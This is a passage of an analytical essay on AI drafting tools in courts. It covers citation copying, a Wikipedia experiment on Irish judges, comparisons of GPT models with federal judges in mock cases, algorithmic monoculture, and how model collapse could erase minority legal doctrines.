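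That number is less impressive than it sounds, because Moriano and Finke apparently chose the six and the 43% to fit the data, and two smoothly falling curves correlate easily. The settings also imply that an average opinion cites 8.6 cases, but the real figure is about 7.3. The model's assumption that judges pick their first six cases at random is unrealistic too. It does show that a lopsided network can arise even if no judge prefers famous cases.

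Popularity returns by another route, though. With those settings, the expected number of citations that a case gains from each new opinion is

$$\frac{6 + 0.3k}{N}$$

where $k$ is the number of citations it already has and $N$ is the number of existing opinions. A case with 100 citations therefore gains new ones six times as fast as a case with none, because a hundred opinions can lead a reader to it. Both explanations predict that cited cases will pull ahead, so citation counts alone can't settle which is right.

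Triangles, in which one opinion cites a second and both cite a third, are better evidence of copying. Copying produces many of them, while in simple models of preferential attachment they become rarer as the network grows. The Supreme Court network has plenty, and the copying model reproduces their distribution fairly well (a correlation of 0.88). This favors copying but doesn't prove it, because a judge who carefully researches a narrow subject from scratch will also end up citing cases that cite one another.

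### Why copying matters for AI drafts

A judge who cites a famous case probably has some idea of what it decided, but one who copies a citation from another opinion may never have read the case and will repeat that opinion's errors about it. The false account of *Dang* in the CorMedix opinion could have spread this way, with each later ruling looking like independent confirmation.

A model that works by retrieval resembles a judge who copies citations, because its answer often includes the cases cited in the rulings it finds. This makes copying easier, and Moriano and Finke's formulas allow a rough estimate of the effect. If opinions stayed the same length but the chance of copying rose from 43% to 80%, the share of cases with more than 100 citations would roughly double, from about one in 390 to about one in 190. The 80% figure is hypothetical, so the result is not a forecast.

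Search tools could also have the opposite effect and make copied citations less common. A clerk with an hour to spare reads the first good opinion and follows its citations, while a search tool can compare thousands of opinions in seconds and might find an apt one that nobody has cited. No study seems to have measured which effect is stronger in courts that use these tools.

The shape of the network also affects how far an error can travel. Koniaris, Anagnostopoulos and Vassiliou (2015) explain in *Network Analysis in the Legal Domain* that networks of this kind are little affected by the loss of a random point but are vulnerable to the loss of their best-connected ones. The same reasoning applies to mistakes. A mistake in a random trial order will probably not spread, because hardly anyone will cite the order, but one in a leading appellate opinion would spread widely. The documented AI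 errors in judges' rulings come mostly from trial courts, so they are less likely to spread.

### Courts that mainly cite statutes

Citation networks also matter in civil-law countries, where judges cite cases heavily. Harašta and colleagues extracted references from 237,723 decisions of the three highest Czech courts and found over 900,000 to other rulings, nearly four per decision. Koniaris and colleagues report that a study of 15,053 Dutch Supreme Court cases confirmed Fowler's results. They also cite a researcher who doubted that citation-network scores are the best way to measure legal authority.

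Evidence from Brazil gives that doubt some support. Tinarrage, Ennes and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court*, examined five of the court's binding statements of law, including one on when police may use handcuffs. The statements were supposed to settle recurring disputes, so one would expect citations to surge and then decline, but citations to all five kept rising. The researchers found no single cause. A heavily cited precedent may be one that everyone accepts or one that people still dispute.

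Earlier research on the same court, which they summarize, found that most of its citations to precedent are procedural, used to explain why the court will not hear a case rather than why one side should win. A count that mixes these with citations on the substance is a poor measure of influence.

Their method may be more useful for studying AI than their result. They trained software on decisions that cite a binding statement, then used it to search a larger collection of 634,068 decisions for cases on the same subject, including cases from before the statement existed. Finding out whether drafting tools are changing judges' habits requires that kind of comparison, because a rise in citations to one precedent means little without knowing how many rulings could have cited it and did not.

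The largest network comes from Ukraine, whose courts must publish all their decisions. Ovcharov (2026), in *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph*, extracted 502 million links from 100.7 million decisions. Most links go to statutes. The paper puts references to other cases at 13.2% of the links in one place and 2.2% in another, so its figures for case citations should be read with caution. Citations are highly concentrated, with 3.3 million decisions citing the criminal code's article on theft. The most cited provisions are also stable. Of the 1,000 provisions that courts cited most from 2007 to 2019, 65.5% were still in the top 1,000 from 2020 to 2026.

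Citation patterns changed abruptly where the legislature acted. A statutory article on collaborating with the occupier, which entered the network after Russia's 2022 invasion, has gained 114,973 citations. A model trained before then and used without a search tool would have no information about it. However, a drafting tool probably has less influence over what Ukrainian judges cite than over what American judges cite, because the charge or claim usually determines which article applies.

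### Seventy-seven Wikipedia articles

All of these studies are observational. Judges may often cite a case because it is easy to find or because it is the best case on the point, and an experiment can separate these explanations in a way that a map of citations cannot.

*User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in Ireland, where fewer than ten legal cases had a Wikipedia article. Law students and faculty at Maynooth University wrote articles on 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions. The researchers paired decisions from the same area of law and the same year that had similar citation histories, then published one randomly chosen article from each pair and withheld the other. Because only chance decided which cases went online, any later difference between the two groups should come from Wikipedia and not from the quality of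 the decisions.

By the end of 2020, cases with a published article were gaining on average 0.12 more citations a month than their counterparts, a 23% increase over the earlier average of 0.52. That overall result is shaky, because chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time if the articles had no effect.

The evidence for an effect is much stronger in the High Court, which hears major cases first. The articles added 0.129 citations a month to an earlier average of 0.193, a rise of 66%, and a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. In the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court, the effect was close to zero. The difference in effect between the levels of court was also statistically significant.

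Their explanation is workload. The High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments and the appeal courts had one for every 26, and High Court judges must also establish the facts. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary workload. Supreme Court judges may already know their own court's decisions, and lawyers probably prepare appeals more thoroughly.

The High Court was also citing fewer cases by then, partly because of the pandemic. Citations to cases without a Wikipedia article fell, while citations to cases with an article held roughly steady. The articles therefore seem to have prevented a decline in citations more than they increased them. Of the 77 articles, 66 went online only in May 2020, so the study covers about seven months of their influence, and whether the effect lasted is unknown.

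The researchers also looked for the articles' wording in later judgments. They had written articles on all 154 cases but published only some, so they could compare judgments with both the published and unpublished articles. After publication, judgments became more similar to the published articles. The increase remained when the researchers removed quotations from the cases themselves, which suggests that judges or lawyers were picking up the students' own descriptions. This evidence is weaker than the citation result. With the quotations removed, the probability of seeing such an increase by chance was between 3.5% and 13.7%, depending on the method, and a similarity score can't be converted into a number of borrowed sentences.

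### What the extra citations did

Thompson and colleagues used labels from a legal database to sort the High Court citations into three types. A positive citation supports the judge's conclusion, a negative one distinguishes the case, and a neutral one describes the legal background. Positive citations rose by 85% from a low base, while negative ones barely moved. The researchers reason that if only lawyers were using Wikipedia, both sides would do so, and judges would distinguish more of these cases as well as follow more. The uneven rise suggests that judges or their assistants were looking for support for conclusions they already favored. The evidence is thin, because the difference between positive and negative citations was only marginally significant and the researchers had no access to the lawyers' filings.

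More than four-fifths of the extra citations (0.108 of 0.129 a month) were neutral background references. A background citation makes a case more visible to later readers, but it may have had nothing to do with who won. The experiment didn't measure whether any case came out differently.

The extra citations were not necessarily a bad thing. Irish Supreme Court decisions bind the High Court, so a judge who learns of one from Wikipedia and then reads it has done better than a judge who misses it. The harm would come from relying on a wrong summary. The researchers did not publish false summaries, so the experiment did not test their effect.

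### From Wikipedia to drafting tools

In the experiment, convenience changed what judges cited even though the law had not changed, and this is the finding that applies best to AI. It happened in the court with the heaviest workload, although judges and lawyers have long known not to rely on Wikipedia for the law. The faulty orders in California, Georgia and Mississippi also began in trial courts with crowded dockets. Thompson and colleagues connect their findings to AI, noting that commercial databases such as vLex had begun to produce case summaries with language models.

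There is reason to think an AI tool would steer judges more strongly than Wikipedia does. Wikipedia mostly helps someone who already has the name of a case, perhaps from a lawyer's brief, and wants to know what it decided. A model can supply the name and write the paragraph that cites the case, so the user has less to do before adopting the suggestion.

Other differences suggest that AI tools may influence citations less than Wikipedia does. Everyone who opens a Wikipedia article sees the same text, whereas a model's answer depends on the question, the product and some randomness, so two clerks who ask about the same issue may receive different cases. Many federal judges reported in the 2025 survey that they had never used AI tools for work.

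A chatbot's errors are also harder to find and fix than Wikipedia's. Anyone can read a Wikipedia article, see who changed it, and correct it. A chatbot's summary usually exists only on one user's screen, so a misreading that hundreds of clerks have received may be noticed only when it appears in their rulings. The experiment also depended on a public source that researchers could make available for some cases and not others. Repeating it with a commercial AI product would require the company's cooperation.

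### Do models prefer famous cases?

The Irish researchers chose at random which cases to promote. A language model does not choose at random, and an obvious concern is that it will promote cases that are already prominent, because those appear most often in its training data.

Models certainly used to know such cases better. The 75% error rate that the Georgia judges quoted in *Shahid* comes from the research in *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave models the names and citations of real cases and asked questions such as which court had decided them, who wrote the opinion and what the central holding was. Models did better on Supreme Court decisions than on those of trial courts, and better on prominent cases than on obscure ones. According to *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025), models did best on cases several years behind current doctrine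 and could fail on very old ones that still applied.

Newer evidence suggests that the bias toward famous cases has weakened. In the Princeton drafting test, one GPT-4o model typically cited cases that were much less prominent than those GPT-3.5 had cited, but without comparable briefs by human lawyers, we can't tell whether it still favored famous ones. Search should weaken the bias further, because a model that retrieves cases doesn't have to remember them. But a search tool that ranks cases by how often courts cite them can introduce its own bias.

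A model that can recall a case won't necessarily favor it over others. To test for such a preference directly, researchers could give a model several real precedents that support a point equally well, shuffle their order, and record whether it keeps choosing the most cited one. Nobody seems to have published such a test for legal cases. It would be inexpensive to run, and a court could reasonably ask a vendor for the results before buying a drafting tool.

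### An illustration with 1,000 rulings

Suppose 1,000 rulings each need one precedent for the same point, and ten precedents are equally apt. If judges spread their citations evenly, each precedent receives 100 citations, and any two together receive 20% of the total.

Now suppose that a drafting tool favors two of the ten precedents, and that 300 of the judges (30%) follow it. Those judges give the favored pair 300 citations, and the other 700, who still choose evenly, give it 140 more. The pair's share rises from 20% to 44%, with 220 citations for each favored precedent and 70 for each of the other eight. In general, if a fraction $s$ of judges follow the tool, the pair's share is $0.2 + 0.8s$.

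The 30% is an assumption. It matches the proportion of surveyed federal judges who used AI for legal research, but those judges did not necessarily adopt the tool's first suggestion. Competition between tools would also weaken the effect. If two tools each had 150 followers and favored different pairs, the four favored precedents would receive 145 citations each instead of 220.

Copying would strengthen it, by an amount that depends heavily on how many judges still do their own research. Suppose that in a second batch of 1,000 rulings, 300 judges follow the original tool, 350 copy the citation from a randomly chosen ruling in the first batch, and 350 choose for themselves. The favored pair now receives 300 + 154 + 70 citations, or 52.4%. If each later batch copies from the one before it in the same proportions, the share levels off at about 57%. If nobody chooses independently and all 700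 copy, the share reaches 60.8% in the second batch and keeps climbing toward 100%.

Every citation in this example is accurate, so no checker would flag any. A clerk who looked up the ten precedents in a citator would find two with three times as many citations as the rest, and would reasonably assume they were the leading cases.

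## Do AI models reason more alike than judges do?

Courts can cite the same precedents and still decide their cases differently, so a shared drafting tool would matter more if it pushed judges toward the same outcomes. Whether it does so depends on how much models vary, compared with judges, when both are given the same facts. Researchers can't measure this from ordinary rulings, because no two cases are identical and the outcome may have been in a model's training data. Some have instead given models simulated cases that real federal judges had already decided.

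### A war crimes appeal

In 2016 the law professors Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a mock appeal. They adapted the appeal from the case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief whom an international tribunal had convicted of helping Bosnian Serb forces commit war crimes. The judges had to decide whether knowingly giving such forces general support was enough to convict, or whether the help had to be "specifically directed" at their crimes.

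Each judge read one of two real, nonbinding precedents. One required specific direction, which favored acquittal, and the other did not, which favored upholding the conviction. The researchers also varied the defendant in a way they intended to be legally irrelevant. He was either remorseful and had worked for reconciliation after the war, or unrepentant and ridiculed the tribunal.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o the same materials, after having it summarize the documents that were too long for it. They ran it 25 times on each of the four versions. The table shows how often the conviction was upheld by the model, the judges, and 91 law students whom Spamann and Klöhn later tested. These rates are calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

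| Defendant | Precedent favors | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remorseful | Conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Remorseful | Acquittal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unrepentant | Conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Unrepentant | Acquittal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges responded mainly to the defendant. They upheld the unrepentant man's conviction 93% of the time and the remorseful man's 56% of the time, though none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. They upheld the remorseful man's conviction more often when the precedent favored acquittal, which seems the reverse of what precedent should do, but with only about eight judges per group, that may well be chance.

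GPT-4o and the students followed the precedent more than the judges did, and the defendant's character hardly affected their decisions. Even so, the model upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of its runs when the precedent favored acquittal. Posner and Saran suspect it is biased toward affirming, which is what appeals courts usually do.

The first row matters most for homogenization. The judges split 40 to 60, while the model reached the same result 25 times out of 25, and Posner and Saran had great difficulty changing it. They gave GPT-4o a famous 1949 article by Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges disagree about a murder case, and asked how each would rule on the war crimes appeal. It predicted that two would affirm, two would reverse and one would be unable to decide. But when they told it to adopt each judge's philosophy itself, it affirmed every time, even for the three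 judges it had predicted would not.

Posner and Saran acknowledge that repeated runs of one model are not equivalent to 25 separate judges, so they also reran the experiment with other models. Twelve of the 14 reruns produced results closer to the students' than to the judges'. Newer models were no closer to the judges. GPT-4o's rates of upholding the conviction differed from the judges' by 21 percentage points on average, and those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro by about 60. The models did vary, however. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was influenced by sympathy, and GPT-4.1 leaned against the precedent at one setting.

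### A car accident and a cap on damages

Critics objected that a war crimes appeal is nothing like a judge's ordinary work. Posner and Saran (2026) responded in *Silicon Formalism* with a routine dispute that Spamann and another law professor, Daniel Klerman, had put to 61 federal judges. In the dispute, a driver's friend is severely injured in a crash, and a court values the friend's pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

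The experiment compares a rule with a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit, spells out what triggers it, while a standard, such as "reasonable care," calls for judgment. Klerman and Spamann told some judges that they were sitting in Wyoming, whose rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. They told others that they were sitting in South Dakota, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both friends lived. They also varied where the crash happened and which friend was more sympathetic, making eight versions of the case.

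OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the answer the researchers considered correct in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy did not explain the judges' choices, but dislike of the cap might. Only 31% of them applied Kansas law, which imposed the cap, although it was the correct choice for 46%. Their use of the cap fell 17 percentage points short of what the law called for under the standard and 8 points short under the rule.

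Gemini 3 Pro, from a rival company, gave the same answers as GPT-5 in every run. Older or weaker models did worse, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92% and Llama 4 Maverick at 75%. GPT-4.1 was as consistent as GPT-5 but scored 50%, because it always applied the law of the state where the friends lived, which was right in South Dakota and wrong in Wyoming.

### Is the stricter judge the better one?

A litigant could reasonably prefer the model. In the mock accident case, $500,000 depended on which judge heard it, and in the war crimes appeal, a man's conviction depended partly on whether the judge liked him. Three of the 31 judges also wrote reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose, an error GPT-4o never made. Posner and Saran mention a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee. A statistical model could have cut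 jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime, partly because many judges weighed factors the law excluded.

The argument against the model is strongest under South Dakota law. The state follows the test in the Restatement, a legal guide that lists the place of injury among the factors to consider, and Posner and Saran doubt that a judge who gave that factor more weight was wrong. One judge chose Kansas law because the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there. If the standard gives judges discretion to choose either answer, a model that always chooses the same one is more consistent than they are but no more accurate.

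Judges who avoid a rule they consider unjust may also give higher courts useful information. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on damages of this kind. The Kansas court did so in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann had finished their experiment.

Posner and Saran conclude from the war crimes study that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge, because it ruled like the students and nobody thinks students make better judges than professionals. This argument is weak because students may be better at one part of the job, such as ignoring irrelevant facts, without being better judges overall. The judges also had only an hour to decide a long case under unfamiliar international law.

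Their explanation for the model's strictness is more convincing. Models learn about judging largely from published opinions and textbooks, which give the legal reasons for a decision and leave out any sympathy the judge felt. They would therefore learn how judges justify their decisions better than how they make them.

### How tightly models' answers cluster

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) tested how AI models and people judge reasonableness, a standard that appears in almost every area of law. They asked 26 models from six companies and about 250 people for the legally reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the notice a landlord gives before entering a home or the length of a traffic stop. Each model answered every question 20 times. Another 250 people gave ideal amounts.

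The models' typical answers were mostly close to the public's, but on 20 of the questions the spread was significantly different, usually because the models' answers varied less. The researchers list how far a typical answer fell from the median answer for 22 questions. By that measure, the models' answers were more tightly grouped than people's on 13 questions, equally grouped on four, and more scattered on five.

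Nearly every model answered 24 hours for the landlord's notice, the period that several states set by statute. Patel and colleagues argue that the models were treating a standard as a rule, and recalling those statutes would explain why. The models may also have been recalling a statute when asked how long the government can detain an immigrant before deportation. Their median answer was 90 days, which is how long federal law gives the government to deport someone after a final order. The public's median was 10 days, and the researchers read the difference as a possible bias toward the government.

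These results have two limitations. The human group consisted of ordinary people, who often decide what is reasonable as jurors, but judges might agree with one another more. The questions also left out the facts of a particular case, and a model that answers "24 hours" in the abstract might give a different answer about a burst pipe.

Patel and colleagues summarize two studies outside law that also found similarities among AI models. In a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, different models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. In the other study, models' answers to creativity tests resembled one another more than people's answers did. Overlapping training data is a likely cause.

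Yet the same model can give different answers to the same question. *Silicon Formalism* cites researchers who asked models to pick the winner of hypothetical legal disputes, using the setting meant to remove randomness. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions. Models may agree more on questions that have a familiar stock answer. That would explain why their answers on detention, despite the median of 90 days, varied more than the public's.

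### The trampoline and the meaning of "landscaping"

Judges have already asked models for answers of this kind. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a landscaper wanted his insurer to defend him after a child was hurt on an in-ground trampoline he had installed. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, decided the case without defining "landscaping." But Judge Kevin Newsom wrote in a concurring opinion that he had asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. He then asked whether installing such a trampoline was landscaping, and ChatGPT answered that it could be.

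Newsom argued that models learn from vast amounts of everyday writing, whereas judges choose among dictionaries and rarely explain the choice. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* summarizes his opinion, including an example in which ChatGPT described a "toboggan" only as a sled, though in some regions the word means a knitted cap. A judge who relied on that answer would have replaced a regional meaning with the national one.

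Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, a robbery case, Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what "physically restrained" means. He asked them each question ten times and discussed how the answers varied, which was a better method. He also published his questions and the answers, while few judges publish their dictionary searches.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), put the *Snell* questions to GPT-3.5 again and got the opposite answer, that installing a trampoline is not typically landscaping. They traced the change to trivial differences in the wording of the model's first answers, which a judge would have thought equivalent. The odds of a yes to the trampoline question fell by 29.8% if the first answer included the phrase "ordinary meaning" and rose by 40.3% if its examples included two man-made features, such as fences and paths.

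Asking several models does not necessarily help. In a divorce dispute about which of two court filings fixed the length of the marriage, Grimmelmann and colleagues offered the two filings as options A and B. GPT-3.5 put a 91% probability on option A both before and after they swapped the filings. Claude 3 Sonnet put 96% on A before the swap and 94% after. These models, from two different companies, both favored option A whichever filing it stood for. GPT-4 Turbo seemed less sensitive to the order of the options, but swapping the spouses' names raised its chance of immediately choosing the second filing from 18.3% to 49.0%.

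These are old models, and a current one might give steadier answers. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that steadier answers would not solve the problem. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a word has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, bypassing the argument through which people would normally choose. "Landscaping" could mean improving how land looks, maintaining it, or altering it in any way. A judge would ordinarily compare these meanings and give reasons that an appeals court or a later judge could criticize.

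The paper argues from examples and does not measure how often this happens. *Snell* is not the best example, because ChatGPT's answer was only that a trampoline "can be considered" part of landscaping, and Newsom was experimenting in a concurrence, which is not binding. But the concern is reasonable where a court adopts a model's definition in a binding opinion. Some judges decide cases narrowly to leave hard questions open, and a tool that always supplies a general definition makes that harder.

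### When a better algorithm makes decisions worse

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's crop if every farmer plants the same variety. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even when conditions are normal and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

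In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm can get its list from its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of those of the rival's evaluator, or from an algorithm that gives every user the same list. Let $F_H$ and $F_A$ be the expected quality of the first hire when the first firm uses a human or the algorithm, respectively. Let $S_{AH}$ be the expected quality of the second hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second used a human, and define $S_{AA}$ and $S_{HH}$ the same way.

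Suppose the algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as a human evaluator. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm then does better with its own evaluator. If the firm picks second and the two lists disagree, it still gets its own top choice instead of the algorithm's second choice. Now improve the algorithm until this advantage disappears:

$$F_A + S_{AA} = F_H + S_{AH}$$

The left side is also the combined quality of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm. If both use humans, the combined quality is $F_H + S_{HH}$, which is higher because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates, making $S_{HH}$ greater than $S_{AH}$. If an algorithm is slightly better than this one, each firm has a reason to adopt it whatever the other does, but together they hire worse people than they would have without it.

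The proof does not apply directly to courts. The firms lose out because they compete for the same people, whereas any number of judges can cite the same precedent. But a second opinion whose mistakes are independent of the first's is still valuable to courts.

The possible loss also has a limit, provided every source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) studies a broader version with any number of firms and sources. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Raghavan's coauthor Jon.) Under that condition, when each firm chooses its source selfishly, the total quality of the hires is at least half of the best achievable. If a source can violate the condition badly enough, the loss has no limit. The legal equivalent of such a source would be a tool that systematically preferred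 an overruled case to the one that replaced it.

### Ten courts and one draft

Courts could both gain and lose by adopting the same AI draft. Suppose ten courts face the same legal question, which has a right answer. If they work separately, each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others. If they all adopt the same AI draft and no judge corrects it, there is a 5% chance that all ten get it wrong.

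| | Ten separate rulings | One shared draft |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong rulings | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that all ten are right | 34.9% | 95% |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 |
| Chance that the courts disagree | 65.1% | 0% |

The shared draft halves the average number of errors, which benefits the people in those cases. But all ten courts now make the same errors. A lawyer who sees that ten courts agree will probably advise a client not to appeal, and the Supreme Court has no split to resolve.

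Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how quickly courts settle their disagreements. Suppose the question comes up once a year in each court, each court sticks to its answer, and a higher court resolves any split correctly after $T$ years. The separate courts make one error a year until then, or $T$ in total. The shared draft averages half an error a year until someone notices, so its average total reaches $T$ after $2T$ years. If splits take five years to resolve, the shared draft has the lower average total for the first decade and the higher one afterward.

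The comparison favors separate courts by assuming that judges' errors are independent. Judges attend similar law schools, read the same briefs and copy one another's citations, so ten of them are wrong together far more often than once in ten billion questions. Assuming that nobody corrects the AI draft also overstates the risk of using it. If each judge independently caught a bad draft half the time, the chance that all ten would sign it would drop from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 20,000. If each caught it only a tenth of the time, the chance would be about 1 in 57. Even mediocre checking greatly reduces the risk, provided that the judges don't all miss the same errors.

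### Uniformity and disagreement

The basic argument for uniformity is fairness. Courts generally assign judges by lot, and it is hard to explain to an injured person why their award should differ by $500,000 depending on the judge. In 1984 Congress ordered the creation of sentencing guidelines because judges were giving very different sentences for similar crimes. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Predictable law also saves money, because people can settle a dispute when both sides know how a court would rule. People without lawyers benefit most when the outcome doesn't depend on knowing the judge.

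Much of the disagreement among judges has little to do with legal rules. If one judge upholds a conviction and another reverses it because they felt differently about the defendant, but both write opinions about precedent, an appeals court comparing the opinions can't learn from them which rule is better and may be misled. A mistake in a shared AI tool is easier to fix in one respect, because the developer can correct it for all later users at once, although the rulings already signed remain.

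The argument for disagreement among courts is that they often don't know the right answer to a new question until several of them have tried. The Supreme Court relied on this in *United States v. Mendoza* (1984), holding that the federal government may argue a legal issue again after losing on it against someone else. The opposite rule, the Court wrote, would hinder the law's development by "freezing the first final decision rendered on a particular legal issue." A drafting tool that gives every court the same answer could have a similar effect, even though no court has decided that the question is closed.

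Courts produce uniformity when a higher court hears both sides, chooses a rule and explains it. A later court can publicly overrule that choice. Uniformity from AI drafting software involves none of these steps. A company may change how its model applies a legal standard when it releases a new version, and judges and litigants would not necessarily know. The problem is worse when an entire national court system uses the same drafting tool.

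Uniformity is therefore most valuable where the law is settled, as with Wyoming's accident rule. A judge who ignores that rule to avoid a cap treats two injured people differently without changing the law for anyone. On open questions and standards, courts have more to lose from a model that gives the same answer every time, and strong performance on rules is not evidence that a model handles standards well.

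A practical compromise might be to borrow a method from content moderation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a system in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case and sends the case to a person if the results conflict. A court could have a model answer several paraphrases of a legal question and, if the answers differ, ask a judge who has not seen the draft to decide the case. This would not catch an error the model makes under every wording, such as GPT-4.1's in Wyoming.

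## What happens when models learn from or retrieve AI-written rulings

A drafting tool's habits, such as always choosing the same precedent, could grow stronger if its own output is fed back into it. This can happen slowly, when AI-drafted rulings become training data for a new model, or quickly, when a search tool retrieves one to help a model answer a question.

### Court opinions as data

US court opinions make excellent training data because they are long, carefully edited and free. The Supreme Court held in 1834 that nobody can hold copyright in its opinions, and it restated the rule for judges generally in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020). So anyone can copy opinions in bulk. Harvard Law School's library scanned about 6.7 million decisions and put them online, and CourtListener offers its collection for download.

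About 6% of the Pile, a public training dataset that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, came from CourtListener. The companies behind the leading commercial models don't publish lists of their training sources, so outsiders can't say how many court opinions those models learned from. The number is probably large, because even older models could sometimes name the court that decided a real case.

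New rulings can reach a model much faster through retrieval than through training, because training data is always somewhat out of date. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had little training data from after September 2021. Westlaw and Lexis sell AI tools that search the companies' own collections before answering. Those collections add new opinions quickly, as they did with the *Mata* opinion and the text of the invented case that the judge had attached to it. How the tools rank rulings is mostly a trade secret.

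An error is easier to remove when a model retrieves it than when the model has learned it in training. The CorMedix opinion stood for 23 days, during which any legal search tool could have retrieved it. Once Neals withdrew it, a database company could delete or flag its copy the same afternoon. A model that had learned the false account of *Dang* from the opinion would keep it until the developer retrained or replaced the model, and a citator warning would not correct it.

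### How model collapse happens

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) is the best-known research on the slow route. It describes a chain in which a first model learns from human text and writes new text, a second model learns from that text, and so on.

Mistakes enter the chain because a finite sample leaves some things out, a model may be too simple to represent everything in the sample, and the training procedure is imperfect. The first problem is enough to cause mistakes on its own, because even a perfect learner can't reproduce what its sample is missing. Rare things are the most likely to be missing, so they disappear first. Much later, the models converge on a narrow output that bears little resemblance to the original.

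To test this on language, the researchers took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia text. They gave it passages of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), had it write the next 64, and trained the next generation of the model on the results. One test passage was about medieval church towers. The first model continued with a muddled but relevant account of church architecture. By the ninth generation, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

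The averages were less dramatic. The researchers measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts real text. The model scored 115 before the extra training and 34 after learning from the real articles. Later generations did worse, but Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that performance stopped declining, with perplexity between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov's group mixed a random 10% of the original text into every round, performance fell only slightly.

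The later models also produced more of the text that was likely under the first model, along with some text the first model would never have produced. If rulings behaved the same way, one would expect boilerplate and invented law to increase together.

### A doctrine found in 5% of rulings

Suppose courts disagree on some point, and 5% of rulings follow a minority doctrine. A new model learns about the point from a random sample of 50 rulings. The chance that the sample contains no ruling with the minority doctrine is

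$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$$

or about 8%. If that happens, and the next model learns only from what this one writes, the doctrine is gone. Resampling can't bring it back, because there is nothing left to sample.

The doctrine can still disappear if it survives the first round. The average sample contains two or three rulings that follow it, but a sample with only one is common. A model that reproduces that proportion, one in 50, will follow the doctrine 2% of the time, and the chance that the next sample of 50 misses it is 36%. By the fifth round, the chance that the doctrine has disappeared is about 45%, and by the tenth it is over 60%.

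Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each round replaces the last, a view that starts with probability $p$ eventually vanishes with probability $1-p$. The minority doctrine here starts at 5%, so it has a 95% chance of dying out and a 5% chance of taking over every ruling, regardless of how well reasoned it is.

Larger samples greatly slow the loss. With 500 rulings instead of 50, the chance of missing the doctrine in the first round is less than one in 100 billion, and the chance of losing it within ten rounds is about 1%. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time a model takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word appeared in the original text. Schaeffer and colleagues apply a similar calculation to all public text and conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing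 total collapse.

That conclusion is less reassuring for law. Training sets contain trillions of words, but a narrow question about a state's filing deadline may have come up in only fifty rulings, and that smaller number is the one that matters.

The example also assumes that a model repeats views in the same proportions as its sources, but many models exaggerate the majority. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes experiments in which translation software turned the English "president" into the masculine French *président* far more often than the feminine *présidente*. When the researchers trained new systems on the software's translations, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared. A drafting tool that always gave the most common answer would eliminate the 5% doctrine from its drafts in the first round, regardless of chance.

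### Adding new text to old

The weak point in all of these calculations is the assumption that each round's text replaces the last. In practice, developers keep old text and add to it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested the difference by training small language models on a large collection of simple children's stories. When each generation learned only from its predecessor's stories, the error rose with every round. When the researchers kept the originals and all the later stories, the error stayed level or fell. (Their "real" data was itself AI-written, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had produced the original collection.)

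They also worked out the mathematics for a simple statistical model, a straight-line fit. If $E_1$ is the first model's error, replacing the data gives an error of $nE_1$ after $n$ rounds, which grows forever. Keeping everything gives at most

$$E_1\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

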